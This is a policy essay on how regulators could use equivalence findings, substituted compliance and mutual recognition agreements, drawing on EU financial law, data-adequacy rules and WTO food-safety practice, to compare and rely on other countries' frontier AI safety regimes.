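# Equivalence and mutual recognition assessments as a way to compare unlike national AI rules

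## What an equivalence assessment is, and what it would replace in AI agreements

An equivalence assessment is a formal comparison in which the authorities of one jurisdiction decide whether another jurisdiction's rules and supervision achieve the same results as their own. If they decide that they do, they rely on the foreign regime in a defined area, and firms that follow their home rules in that area do not have to satisfy a second set. Regulators in the European Union and the United States have worked this way in finance for over a decade. The EU also uses a version of this to decide which countries may receive Europeans' personal data freely.

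Advanced AI is an obvious candidate for equivalence assessment because governments regulate it so differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, collects the main approaches. The EU has a comprehensive law with duties that vary by actor and risk. China issues separate rules for generative AI services, for the labelling of synthetic content and for human-like chatbots. Britain funds an institute that has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones. Singapore runs a sandbox for trying out evaluations, and Japan combines a law that promotes AI with guidelines for business. These measures are too different to add up, and it is hard even to say which of these governments has promised more.

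International declarations have so far hidden the difficulty behind loose wording. Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says developers will support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also ties this to existing practices. A developer that sends every model to outside testers keeps this promise, but arguably so does one that never finds outside testing appropriate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no real force. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

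The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, so each authority can write its own standards. "Recognized" could also cover accepting a standard that another state wrote, but the text contains no method for deciding when an authority should do this.

Published versions of the Paris call differ in their lists of endorsers and in their wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, and omitted the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes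 verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian copy does not.

### Why a common unit is hard to find

Climate negotiators have a way out of this problem because emissions are a physical quantity. They convert states' very different pledges into tonnes of greenhouse gas, which lets them add up the pledges, compare the total with what the climate requires, and see which states are doing less than others. Even so, slides from talks in Bangkok, archived by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2011), show that the parties first had to settle the base year, the start of the commitment period, how to count forests and land use, and which offsets to allow. The slides also contrast "diversity" with "comparability" and conclude that comparability needs rigorous, internationally defined rules.

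The nearest thing AI has is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three advantages of this measure: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and data centre operators may be able to verify it from outside. Governments already use compute thresholds, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sets out the main ones: the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26.

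But a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) put the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold. If the factor is *r*, a capability that takes *C* operations today takes *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years, so a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log *r* years. That is about 25 months at the slow end and just under seven months at the fast end. The old US threshold was ten times the EU's, so a model that only just reached it could be matched about two years later, or much sooner, by one that only just reaches the EU threshold.

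Proposals disagree about which way a threshold should move. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising it over time so that the duties keep applying to only a handful of frontier systems. *The Closing Window* argues that it must come down once developers can train a dangerous model below it. Both positions make sense because the first threshold is meant to identify frontier systems and the second to track a fixed level of danger, but a single number cannot do both for long.

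Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length when used. None of the three threshold regimes he compares covers computing done while a model is in use. Developers can also reuse or distil existing models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this yields comparable capability for substantially less compute and may keep a model under the threshold.

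Defenders of compute thresholds know most of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a pragmatic, if indirect, proxy for risk, and argues for using it as a trigger instead of test results because no set of tests can cover every danger. Ansari also keeps thresholds as a first screen. That seems right for deciding which models a rule should cover, but a commitment is about what the state then does with those models. If two governments adopted the same threshold of 10^26, their commitments would look the same when measured in compute, even if one required developers to publish a document and the other required them to obtain permission before release.

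Spending is easier to add up, but it is a worse measure. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that governments had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. A spending target would count money spent on such a body the same as money spent on a regulator that can stop a release.

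Counting tests has a different problem. The World Internet Conference survey points out that the same model can get different verdicts under different risk classifications, benchmarks and red-team tasks (exercises in which people try to make a model misbehave). Some evaluations measure what a model could do with no safeguards, and others measure the risk that remains with safeguards on, so a total that mixes the two has no clear meaning. The standard reporting format that the Paris Call signatories promised would make individual results easier to read, but a count would still give a week of expert attacks the same weight as an afternoon of automated questions.

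A composite index doesn't avoid these problems by measuring many things at once. The World Internet Conference grades 24 countries on 22 indicators but warns readers not to treat the result as a ranking. The warning is sensible, because countries with similar overall grades have quite different mixes of strengths. Counts of legal provisions mislead in the same way, by making jurisdictions look more alike than they are. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

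### Four ways to live with foreign rules

In an equivalence assessment, an authority uses its own regime as the standard, instead of a common unit, and judges whether one other regime gets comparable results by whatever means it uses. People often confuse this with three related arrangements, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose country A requires every frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator before release, while in country B a state institute does the testing.

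Under harmonisation, A and B agree on one rule and both enact it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international body to set such standards and help countries apply them. It pointed to existing organisations that monitor whether jurisdictions adopt best-practice rules on money laundering, aviation and shipping. Harmonisation removes the need to compare unlike rules, but countries must first agree on the content, which is difficult for AI. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, Howell and Ifayemi's study of documentation rules across eight frameworks, describes the lack of consensus on how to manage AI risks as a significant obstacle and warns against settling on a lowest common denominator.

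Under equivalence, A and B both keep their own rules. A's authority studies B's regime and decides whether B's institute keeps dangerous models off the market about as reliably as A's evaluators do. If it does, B's developers can release models in A without hiring an evaluator. The finding is unilateral, so A's developers gain nothing in B unless B makes its own finding. A also keeps monitoring B's regime and can revoke the finding. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* distinguishes equivalence from mutual recognition by these features, and adds that a foreign country has no right of appeal when the EU withdraws a finding.

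In mutual recognition, A and B negotiate a treaty in which each accepts the other's rules despite the differences, generally without continuing checks. It works best between states that already trust each other's institutions, as EU members more or less do in their internal market.

Most mutual recognition agreements between distant partners cover only conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets legal requirements. A would accept the report from B's institute as evidence but still apply its own rule about which results are good enough for release. This avoids a second round of testing and leaves A's law unchanged. It is the least demanding of the four and so perhaps the most likely to come first in AI. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* already asks whether evaluations done for the EU could be accepted elsewhere, and regards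 the rules for the most capable models as the sharpest test. But the groundwork is thin, since fewer than 30 percent of the countries in the World Internet Conference survey have reasonably stable arrangements in the category that covers mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

### Where regulators already do this

Most of the EU's main financial laws allow the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt an equivalence decision for a foreign country. The Commission must verify that the foreign rules are legally binding, that authorities supervise firms effectively, and that the rules achieve the same results as the EU's. A decision covers one activity, such as clearing derivatives, and never a country's whole financial sector.

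The American counterpart is substituted compliance, under which a foreign firm meets a US duty by obeying its home rules. The regulator, such as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for derivatives, first issues a comparability determination, which is an order that finds the home rules comparable and sets conditions. The US duty stays in force, but the firm has another way to meet it.

When the Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough, it adopts an adequacy decision, and companies may then send data there without further safeguards. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years. The EU Court of Justice has held it to a stricter standard on these decisions than it faces in finance.

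These precedents are not easy to apply to AI. In finance, the Commission's first condition is that a country's rules be legally binding, and according to *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law*, countries that rely on soft law or industry self-regulation cannot obtain recognition. Before comparing any outcomes, an AI authority that copied this condition would set aside nearly four in five of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped. Lawmakers have nonetheless begun to borrow the idea of equivalence. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes clauses in California, New York and Illinois that let developers meet certain state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard.

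Equivalence findings also can't be added up to show how much safety a group of regimes achieves together. Each finding is one regime's judgement of one other, so ten regimes that all wanted to rely on each other would need ninety findings and would still have no total. Whether an international agreement could work despite these limits depends on how reliable the assessments are.

### The steps of an assessment

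An assessment runs roughly in the following order, and political interests can enter at any point.

1. The assessing authority decides what a positive finding will do: which duties it lifts, for which firms and which models. In AI the boundaries need early attention. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that no US state law yet reaches as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU's rules do, so a finding about incident reports alone would be a far smaller matter than a finding about the whole regime.
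2. It chooses how similar the outcomes must be. "Comparable" is an easier test to pass than "essentially equivalent", and a foreign regime can pass one and fail the other on the same facts.
3. It compares the rules provision by provision. For each of its own rules it works out the purpose, then looks for whatever in the foreign regime serves that purpose, which may sit in a different law or under a different name.
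4. It checks that the foreign rules work in practice, which means looking at the supervisor's powers, staff and record of using them.
5. It makes the decision, in full or in part, with or without conditions and a time limit. From then on it monitors the foreign regime, and amends or withdraws the finding if the results no longer hold.

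## Deciding what a positive finding will do

An assessing authority should decide the legal effect of a positive finding before it compares any rules, because the effect determines how much harm a mistake could do. In the earlier example, country A relies on outside evaluators and country B on a state institute. A might let B's developers submit the incident reports they already file at home instead of filling out A's form. If A has misjudged B's reporting rules, it loses some information. But if A lets B's developers release models without an outside evaluator and has misjudged B's institute, a dangerous model could reach A's market. A can therefore check the reporting rules fairly quickly, but it should examine the institute much more closely.

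EU financial law is a good place to study the options because its equivalence findings have very different effects.

### What firms gain

Only a few kinds of finding let foreign firms into the EU market, and many mainly help EU firms. Banks, for instance, have to fund part of their lending with their own capital. As Deslandes, Dias and Magnus explain in *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* (2019), a finding can allow an EU bank to treat a loan to a company in the foreign country like a loan to a company in the EU. Without the finding, the bank would need more capital for the same loan. The finding doesn't give the foreign country's banks any right to lend in the EU.

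No finding can open the EU market to foreign firms for lending, deposit-taking, payments or investment services to ordinary savers. Foreign firms generally need an EU subsidiary to offer these services. Deslandes and colleagues link this gap to EU law's stricter protection of retail customers.

A staff assessment, the European Commission's *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017), lists the effects of the different findings. These examples show the range:

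| Area | What a positive finding allows |
|---|---|
| Clearing of derivatives | Clearing houses in the foreign country can seek recognition to serve EU banks and trading venues |
| Credit ratings | Foreign agencies can seek certification, so that EU firms can use their ratings of foreign borrowers |
| Foreign derivatives exchanges | EU firms avoid the costlier treatment of derivatives traded outside an exchange |
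| Company accounts | Foreign companies subject to EU disclosure rules can present accounts under their home standards |
| Auditing | EU member states can exempt foreign auditors from some or all of their registration and oversight rules |
| Mining and logging | EU companies can reuse a foreign report on their payments to governments |

An AI authority could likewise start with a finding that gives foreign developers no new rights. It might require fewer checks from domestic companies that build on a model from an equivalent country. A mistaken finding would still matter, since these companies would be relying on foreign testing, but the authority would keep control over who may release a model.

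### Whole countries or single firms

*Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* distinguishes country-level findings, which concern a country's rules and supervision, from firm-level findings about one company. The EU often uses both in sequence. A foreign central counterparty, a clearing house that stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if one defaults, needs more than equivalent rules in its home country to serve EU banks. *The European Commission's Equivalence Decisions for Third-Country Central Counterparties* (De Houwer and De Smet, 2025) describes the country-level finding as one condition in a longer recognition procedure. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) then decides on each clearing house. The second step would be easier for investment firms, because ESMA registers them and collects information but does not authorise them again.

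Even within one activity, the Commission can limit a country-level finding to certain products, types of firm or foreign authorities. A European Banking Authority register (EBA, 2025) lists only four numbered categories for Argentina in its column on equivalent bank rules.

A country-level finding lets A rely on B's supervisor and also covers future developers. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, A could instead recognize individual firms, accepting a careful developer in B even if B's law is weak. But nobody in B would then have the power to make the developer keep its promises, so A would have to supervise it from abroad. If B hosts only one or two developers, A should probably examine both the law and the firms.

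### Acting alone or by treaty

The EU has sometimes signed a treaty instead of making a unilateral finding, as it did on insurance with Switzerland and the United States. A treaty commits both sides and gives firms more certainty, but with a unilateral finding the assessing authority can correct a mistake without first negotiating with the other side. I expect the ability to correct mistakes to matter more for AI, because nobody has much experience of how well foreign supervisors work.

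An authority can also avoid the comparison. Under what the European Commission calls national treatment, foreign firms obey the same rules as domestic ones, so the regulator need not understand foreign law. Other countries, such as Japan and Switzerland, look only at selected aspects of foreign firms' activities, and some regulators can grant broad exemptions. According to the staff assessment, equivalence is of limited use where a foreign country has no regime, or has one that works less well than the EU's or produces markedly different results.

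Whichever form it chooses, the authority has to decide whether to ask for the same treatment in return. Reciprocity was the original purpose of equivalence in EU finance. Lawmakers introduced the concept in a 1989 banking directive so that foreign firms would not have better access to the EU than EU firms had abroad, according to the European Capital Markets Institute (ECMI, 2020). Today only the laws on derivatives and on markets in financial instruments make reciprocity mandatory, according to *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law*. The European Commission may still consider it under other laws, and in its policy paper *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) it promised to keep looking at how foreign countries treat EU firms.

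Reciprocity gives the assessing authority bargaining power, but it is not evidence about safety. If A refuses to rely on B's institute because B shuts out A's developers, nobody can infer from the refusal whether the institute does good work. An AI authority that wants reciprocity should therefore make it a separate condition and publish its judgement of the foreign regime whether or not that condition is met.

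### How the Commission reaches a decision

In finance, the EU provides for equivalence in individual laws rather than in one general law. Clauses called empowerments allow the European Commission to make a finding, and each clause sets out the criteria for that finding and its effect. In 2019, the Commission counted around 40 of these clauses in 17 laws. It had never used some of them, and it concluded that a single procedure for all of them would be extremely difficult to run. Some clauses add criteria to the usual test of binding rules, effective supervision and equal results. These may cover professional secrecy, money laundering, or whether the foreign country has its own system for recognising EU firms.

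A foreign country can ask for an assessment but has no right to one. Before starting one, the Commission weighs the likely benefits for EU market participants. It then explains the process and expected timetable to the foreign authority, sends questionnaires and discusses the answers. Because the aim is to find out how the foreign rules and supervisors produce the results that EU law requires, much of the evidence comes from the authority being assessed.

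The Commission often takes technical advice from ESMA or its counterparts for banking and insurance. How much they contribute depends on the clause. The 2017 staff assessment acknowledged that the laws did not define these bodies' role consistently and did not always require equal attention to rules and supervision. Since then, the Commission has generally published its draft decisions for 30 days of public comment.

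Even a country that meets every criterion may not get a positive finding. The European Commission treats the criteria as necessary but keeps discretion over the result, and also considers wider policy on matters such as sanctions, tax and money laundering. In 2019 it let its finding on Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a broader agreement with Switzerland. Because of this discretion, an outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal means the foreign rules failed the criteria or the Commission had other reasons.

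Most findings are implementing acts, which the European Commission can adopt only after member state representatives have voted on them in a committee. The European Parliament can send observers but has no formal role. Some clauses instead require a delegated act, which either the Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. The Commission's *Equivalence decisions on Regulation (EU) No 648/2012* (2023) lists delegated acts that change which public bodies are exempt from the EU's derivatives law. The Commission also used a delegated act in September 2025 to renew its provisional findings on insurance rules in Brazil, Japan and Mexico.

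By February 2017 the European Commission had made 212 equivalence decisions for 32 jurisdictions. Japan had 17, the United States and Canada 16 each, Australia 13, Brazil 12 and Singapore 11, so these six accounted for two-fifths of the total. By July 2019 there were over 280 decisions for more than 30 countries. That seems to be the latest overall total, and the Commission now lists its decisions law by law without adding them up. For bank capital rules, EBA (2025) counts 26 equivalent jurisdictions, up from 17 on the first list in 2014.

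The overall totals are a poor measure of how far the EU relies on foreign regulation. They seem to count each country separately even when one legal act covers many, as the 2014 banking list did. They also count a finding about reports on logging payments the same as one about the clearing of derivatives.

### An interest rate from New Zealand

A recent example involves financial benchmarks. These are published figures, such as average interest rates, that many contracts use to work out what one party owes the other. EU firms had contracts worth more than 50 billion euros that used New Zealand's Bank Bill Benchmark Rate. A transitional period that let them use such foreign benchmarks freely had been extended several times and was due to end on 31 December 2025.

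*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2197* (2025) describes three ways to keep a foreign benchmark in use after that date. The European Commission could find the country's regime equivalent, ESMA could recognise the administrator (the company that produces the benchmark), or an administrator in the EU could endorse the benchmark. In this case the Commission made a country-level finding on 30 October 2025.

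To assess the content of the rules, the Commission considered whether New Zealand ensured compliance with principles from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators. It also checked that the rules were binding and that the country's Financial Markets Authority enforced them. Licensing is optional for benchmark administrators in New Zealand, and the licence conditions bind only those that have a licence. The Commission therefore limited its finding to benchmarks whose administrator is licensed.

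According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts equivalence decision for New Zealand's financial benchmarks* (2025), New Zealand developed its benchmark system specifically so that administrators who opted in could reach the EU market. Reciprocity was not an obstacle, because EU administrators need no licence for their benchmarks to be used in New Zealand.

The finding still had no effect on the Bank Bill rate until its administrator had a licence. Scoop's *EU Allows Continued Use Of New Zealand Regulated Financial Benchmarks* reported that the New Zealand regulator then granted one to New Zealand Financial Benchmark Facility Limited, which let EU firms keep using the rate from 1 January 2026. The two supervisors also agreed to exchange information. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA and FMA sign MoU on benchmarks* (2025), their agreement covers prompt notice of breaches and allows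 on-site inspections in exceptional cases.

The optional licence could help with AI, where few national provisions are binding. A country that prefers voluntary guidelines could offer a licence with binding duties to developers that want recognition abroad. Another country could then rely on the licence without judging the guidelines. But the finding would cover only the developers that opted in, and it would provide little information about how safe AI development in the first country was overall.

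### Larger risks, closer scrutiny

The European Commission examines some countries more closely than others. Under what it calls proportionality, it first identifies the risks of greater EU exposure to a foreign regime, then applies the criteria with those risks in mind. It considers the size of the foreign market, its links with EU markets, and the chance that firms would use a positive finding to get around EU rules. It may expect stronger assurances from "high-impact" countries, meaning those for which EU firms are likely to make heavy use of a positive finding.

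Two countries with similar rules can face different assessments. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* gives the example of clearing houses, where the Commission was stricter with the United States than with Singapore, although Singapore had taken inspiration from American law. This is defensible, because many more EU firms would suffer if a large American clearing house failed. EU legislation has since applied the same idea by imposing extra requirements on foreign clearing houses that are systemically important to the EU. As a last resort, the EU can make them serve EU firms from an entity authorised in the EU.

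Proportionality also gives the Commission room to favour some countries over others. World Trade Organization rules on services limit this by requiring members to treat financial firms from different countries equally unless they have prudential reasons not to, such as protecting financial stability. A country that gets a stricter assessment can therefore reasonably ask which risk justifies it.

An AI authority would need its own definition of a high-impact country. The number of domestic users is the nearest equivalent of market share, but a model with few users could still help someone build a weapon. The capability of a country's models should probably count for more than its sales, so a small country with one frontier developer would rank near the top.

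### Accepting tests instead of rules

Mutual recognition agreements on conformity assessment have a narrower effect, because each side accepts the other's evidence but not its rules. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in May 1998, with annexes on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and medicine factories. Under the telecommunications annex, a European laboratory could test equipment against American rules and certify it for the American market, and an American laboratory could do the reverse.

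The annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility came into use, partly because the US Federal Communications Commission was already handing much of its certification work to private bodies. The electrical safety annex went badly because the American workplace safety regulator insisted on judging European laboratories under its own accreditation programme. The medical devices annex never became fully operational either. In both cases, an American agency would have remained responsible for domestic safety while relying on bodies that someone else had chosen.

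Mutual recognition of medicine factory inspections is now the agreement's best-known success, but it stalled at first too. The original annex gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) three years to assess EU member states' inspectorates, and the FDA did not finish in time. A 2012 US law gave it clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its staff observed EU inspectorates as they audited one another. An amended annex took effect in November 2017, by which time the FDA had recognised eight member states. It recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019.

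Each side can now use the other's inspection reports instead of sending its own inspectors to the same factory, though it keeps the right to inspect. Neither accepts the other's decision to approve a medicine. The narrow scope and the similarity of the two sides' manufacturing standards probably helped. Both regulators also gained directly, because they could send the freed inspectors to factories in other countries. The American workplace regulator had no comparable reason to accept European laboratories.

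AI testing could follow the same route, and Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows foreign bodies to assess AI systems if their home country has an agreement with the EU. But AI evaluators don't yet share standards as settled as those for making medicines, so A's evaluators would need to sit in on B's tests, and perhaps repeat some of them, before A could rely on the reports. If B had several testing bodies, A would do better to recognise them one at a time, as the FDA did with the European inspectorates.

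## Choosing how similar the outcomes must be

Once an authority decides what a positive finding will do, it needs a test for making one. The main legal tests differ in how large a gap in results they allow and in who must prove that the gap is small enough. None of them requires a foreign country to copy the assessing authority's rules.

### What the legal tests say

One version of the American comparability test for derivatives, Rule 23.106, covers the capital that certain dealers must hold and the financial reports they must file. Foreign requirements must have "comparable objectives with, and achieve comparable outcomes to" the American ones, but need not match them in every respect, according to an order from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2024).

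Comparing the objectives of rules as well as their outcomes could matter for AI. Suppose country B's export controls happen to delay the release of dangerous models. The outcome might look good for a while, but B could lift the controls for trade reasons without considering safety.

EU financial law sets a looser standard than "same results". Individual laws refer to a "substantial result" or a "comparable level", according to *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law*. Neither phrase specifies how much weaker a foreign result can be, so the European Commission has to decide that in each case.

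The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a newer test for personal data to the UK's version of the EU data protection regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The test came fully into force for ministers' decisions on 5 February 2026. A minister can approve transfers to a country only if its standard of protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's. The minister must consider, among other things, the rule of law, the powers of the enforcement authority, the available redress and the country's "constitution, traditions and culture". Organisations that rely on contracts or similar safeguards must apply a version of the test themselves, "acting reasonably and proportionately", in light of the kind and amount of data they send.

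EU data law requires foreign countries to provide "adequate" protection. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that this protection need not be identical to the EU's, but must in fact be "essentially equivalent". A country can use different means if they prove effective in practice. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports that a lower EU court likewise held in 2025 that the test does not require identical institutions.

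It is unclear how much stricter the EU's data test is than Britain's. *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, concludes that a foreign framework no longer has to match the EU regulation "in form or substance" to satisfy the UK. But the EU court never required a match in form, and protection that is not materially lower, which is what the UK requires, is arguably equal in substance.

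The surrounding rules differ more clearly. The European Commission must verify that a country has an independent data protection authority, whereas the British list mentions only the authority's existence and powers. The UK regulation's chapter *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* also allows the minister to consider the "desirability of facilitating transfers". This can't replace the test, but it could influence a close decision.

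The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers measures that protect human, animal and plant health, such as food safety rules. Article 4 requires an importing country to accept different measures as equivalent if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's "appropriate level" of protection. The exporter must also give the importer reasonable access for inspections and tests.

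Article 4 gives an exporting country that proves its case a right to recognition, which no country has in EU finance. But the importing country chooses the level of protection, and the exporting country has to produce the evidence. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only 36 recognition decisions since 1995. They attribute the low number to the structure of the duty to recognize, which they think leaves importing countries a broad right to refuse.

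### What to measure against

Most authorities compare foreign rules with their own law, but this could mean comparing them with either the level of safety the law is meant to achieve or the level it achieves in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body distinguished between the two in a dispute over Australian salmon imports. On one reading of its report, an importing country can reject a foreign measure that works as well as its own if neither achieves the level of safety the country has declared.

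Delev and Greaves Siew reject this reading because it would let importers exclude foreign goods by declaring a level that they don't reach. They argue that the exporter should only have to match what the importer's own measures achieve. A decision of the WTO's food safety committee, reprinted in WTO (2021), supports them. Under that decision, if the exporter shows that its measure has "the same effect in achieving the objective", the importer should recognise it. The importer should deal separately with any gap between its declared level and its results.

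An AI authority should also compare the results that each side's rules achieve. If A's law bans all dangerous models from the market, B can never show that it meets this standard, but A's own evaluators probably can't show that A meets it either.

The other option is an international standard, such as the market regulators' principles that the European Commission used to assess New Zealand's benchmarks. The CFTC compares a country's rules with its own, but also considers whether the country's methods for calculating capital follow international standards.

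A shared standard would save work if many countries wanted to assess one another, because they could reuse much of the evidence. It would also stop an authority from treating the peculiarities of its own law as essential. During the negotiations that created the WTO, one delegation proposed requiring importers to justify rejecting a method that followed an international standard. Article 4 contains no such rule, so the exporter still has to prove its case.

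Food regulators can use international standards as a yardstick because they have so many. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body for food standards, has published well over ten thousand standards, guidelines and codes, according to *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems*, a paper by current and former Commission officials (Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt, 2024). Most of these texts set numerical limits for things like additives and pesticide residues. AI regulators have no comparable set of limits, so for now they would mostly have to use their own regimes as the yardstick.

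Even where a standard exists, it may be weaker than an authority wants. WTO rules let a country seek more protection than the international standard provides if it has a scientific justification or has properly set a higher level for itself. Companies may also influence the standard. Delev and Greaves Siew mention concerns about Coca-Cola's role in representing Mexico in Codex debates about health warnings on sugary drinks. The risk seems at least as great in AI, where a few developers have much of the expertise.

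### Rule by rule or as a whole

An authority can require each foreign rule to achieve the same result as the corresponding domestic rule, or it can compare the combined results of the two regimes. Under the second approach, a foreign regime's stronger rules can make up for its weaker ones.

The British data test takes the second approach, because the law refers to protection "taken as a whole". The CFTC calls its approach holistic and says it does not compare requirements line by line. But it compares only capital and financial reporting rules, so a country can't make up for weak capital requirements with, say, excellent rules on customer complaints.

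Food safety law provides for recognising both individual measures and whole systems. Delev and Greaves Siew argue that Article 4 requires countries to recognise individual measures but lets them choose whether to recognise whole systems. Codex adopted guidelines for judging individual measures and sets of measures in 2003, and guidelines for entire national food control systems only in 2023.

The EU Court of Justice looks at the overall level of protection but treats some failures as too serious for strengths elsewhere to offset. In *Schrems* it held that legislation giving people no way to pursue legal remedies fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection. On this reasoning, a country that gave people no remedy would not be found equivalent, even if its security rules were excellent.

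### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Regime A detects 80 percent of the dangerous faults in AI models and gets developers to correct half of those it detects. Regime B detects only 50 percent but gets developers to correct 80 percent of those. If each regime starts with 1,000 faults of similar seriousness, the results are:

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 800 | 500 |
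| Detected and corrected | 400 | 400 |
| Detected but not corrected | 400 | 100 |
| Never detected | 200 | 500 |
| Share of all faults corrected | 40% | 40% |

The share corrected is the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in B. If A compares overall outcomes, B passes. If A compares each rule separately, B passes on correction but fails on detection.

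Both regimes leave 600 faults in place, but A knows of 400 of them and B knows of only 100. A could warn users about the known faults, restrict the affected models or correct more faults later. B can do little about the 500 faults that nobody has found. But A's list of uncorrected faults would be valuable to an attacker who stole it. Whether the two outcomes are equal depends on what each regime does with its knowledge, which the 40 percent figure doesn't measure.

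A purely overall comparison would also accept some odd regimes, such as one that detected only 40 percent of faults but corrected all of those. A could avoid this by combining the two approaches, for example by requiring B to detect at least 70 percent of faults and correct about 40 percent of all faults. B would then fail, but a regime that detected 70 percent and corrected 60 percent of those would pass, because it would correct 42 percent of all faults.

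The legal tests matter more when the outcomes differ slightly. Suppose B got developers to correct only 70 percent of the faults it detected, or 35 percent of the total, which is five percentage points less than A. None of the tests sets a maximum shortfall, so A would have to decide whether 50 fewer corrected faults in every 1,000 is a "material" difference or whether the outcomes are still "comparable". If A had promised in its law to correct 60 percent, both A and B would fail under the stricter reading of Article 4.

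### The information each approach needs

To compare rule by rule, A needs the text of B's rules, the purpose of each of its own rules, and evidence about how well each pair works. The CFTC gets much of this from the applicant, which can be a firm, a trade association or a foreign regulator. The application must describe the objectives of the foreign rules, the specific provisions that cover each element of the American rules, and the foreign authority's ability to supervise and enforce them. The CFTC also writes its own description of the foreign law and lets the applicant check it for errors before relying on it.

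The assessing authority has to supply information too, because otherwise the exporter would not know what it had to prove. Under the food safety committee's decision, an importer should explain the purpose of its measure, identify the risk, state the level of protection it wants and provide a copy of its risk assessment or a technical justification based on an international standard. It should normally respond to a request within six months.

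An overall comparison can skip some of the detail about individual rules, but it needs an estimate of the total number of faults, which is much harder to get. B's records would show that it detected 500 faults and corrected 400 of them, but not that it missed another 500. A regime with poor detection could therefore look very effective in its own records, because it would correct most of the faults it detected.

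A could estimate the total by having its own evaluators test the same models separately. Suppose they found 400 faults, 200 of which B's institute had also found. This would suggest that B detects about half of all faults. Since B found 500, the total would be about 1,000. This estimate assumes that the two teams' findings are independent. If both use similar tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, and B's detection rate will look better than it is.

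Another method is to plant known faults in test models and count how many B finds, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate of B's detection rate. If B found 10 of 20 planted faults, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 27 to 73 percent, so A could not tell whether B met a minimum of 70 percent. If B found 50 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent, and B would clearly fall short. Even then, the result would be useful only if the planted faults resembled real ones.

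When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof can matter more than the wording of the test. After the smaller trial, B would fail if it had to prove that it met the minimum, but pass if A had to prove that B didn't. A also has to run the same trials on its own evaluators, because it needs its own results to judge whether B's are similar.

### How strict to be

The best argument for strictness is that firms may use countries with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. The CJEU reasoned that companies could easily get around EU data protection by sending data to countries with weaker protection. An AI developer could likewise release its models from B if B's tests were easier to pass and A accepted the results. The court also limited the European Commission's discretion because privacy is a fundamental right and a mistake could affect many people. A dangerous model could also affect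 many people, and A might not be able to recall it after release.

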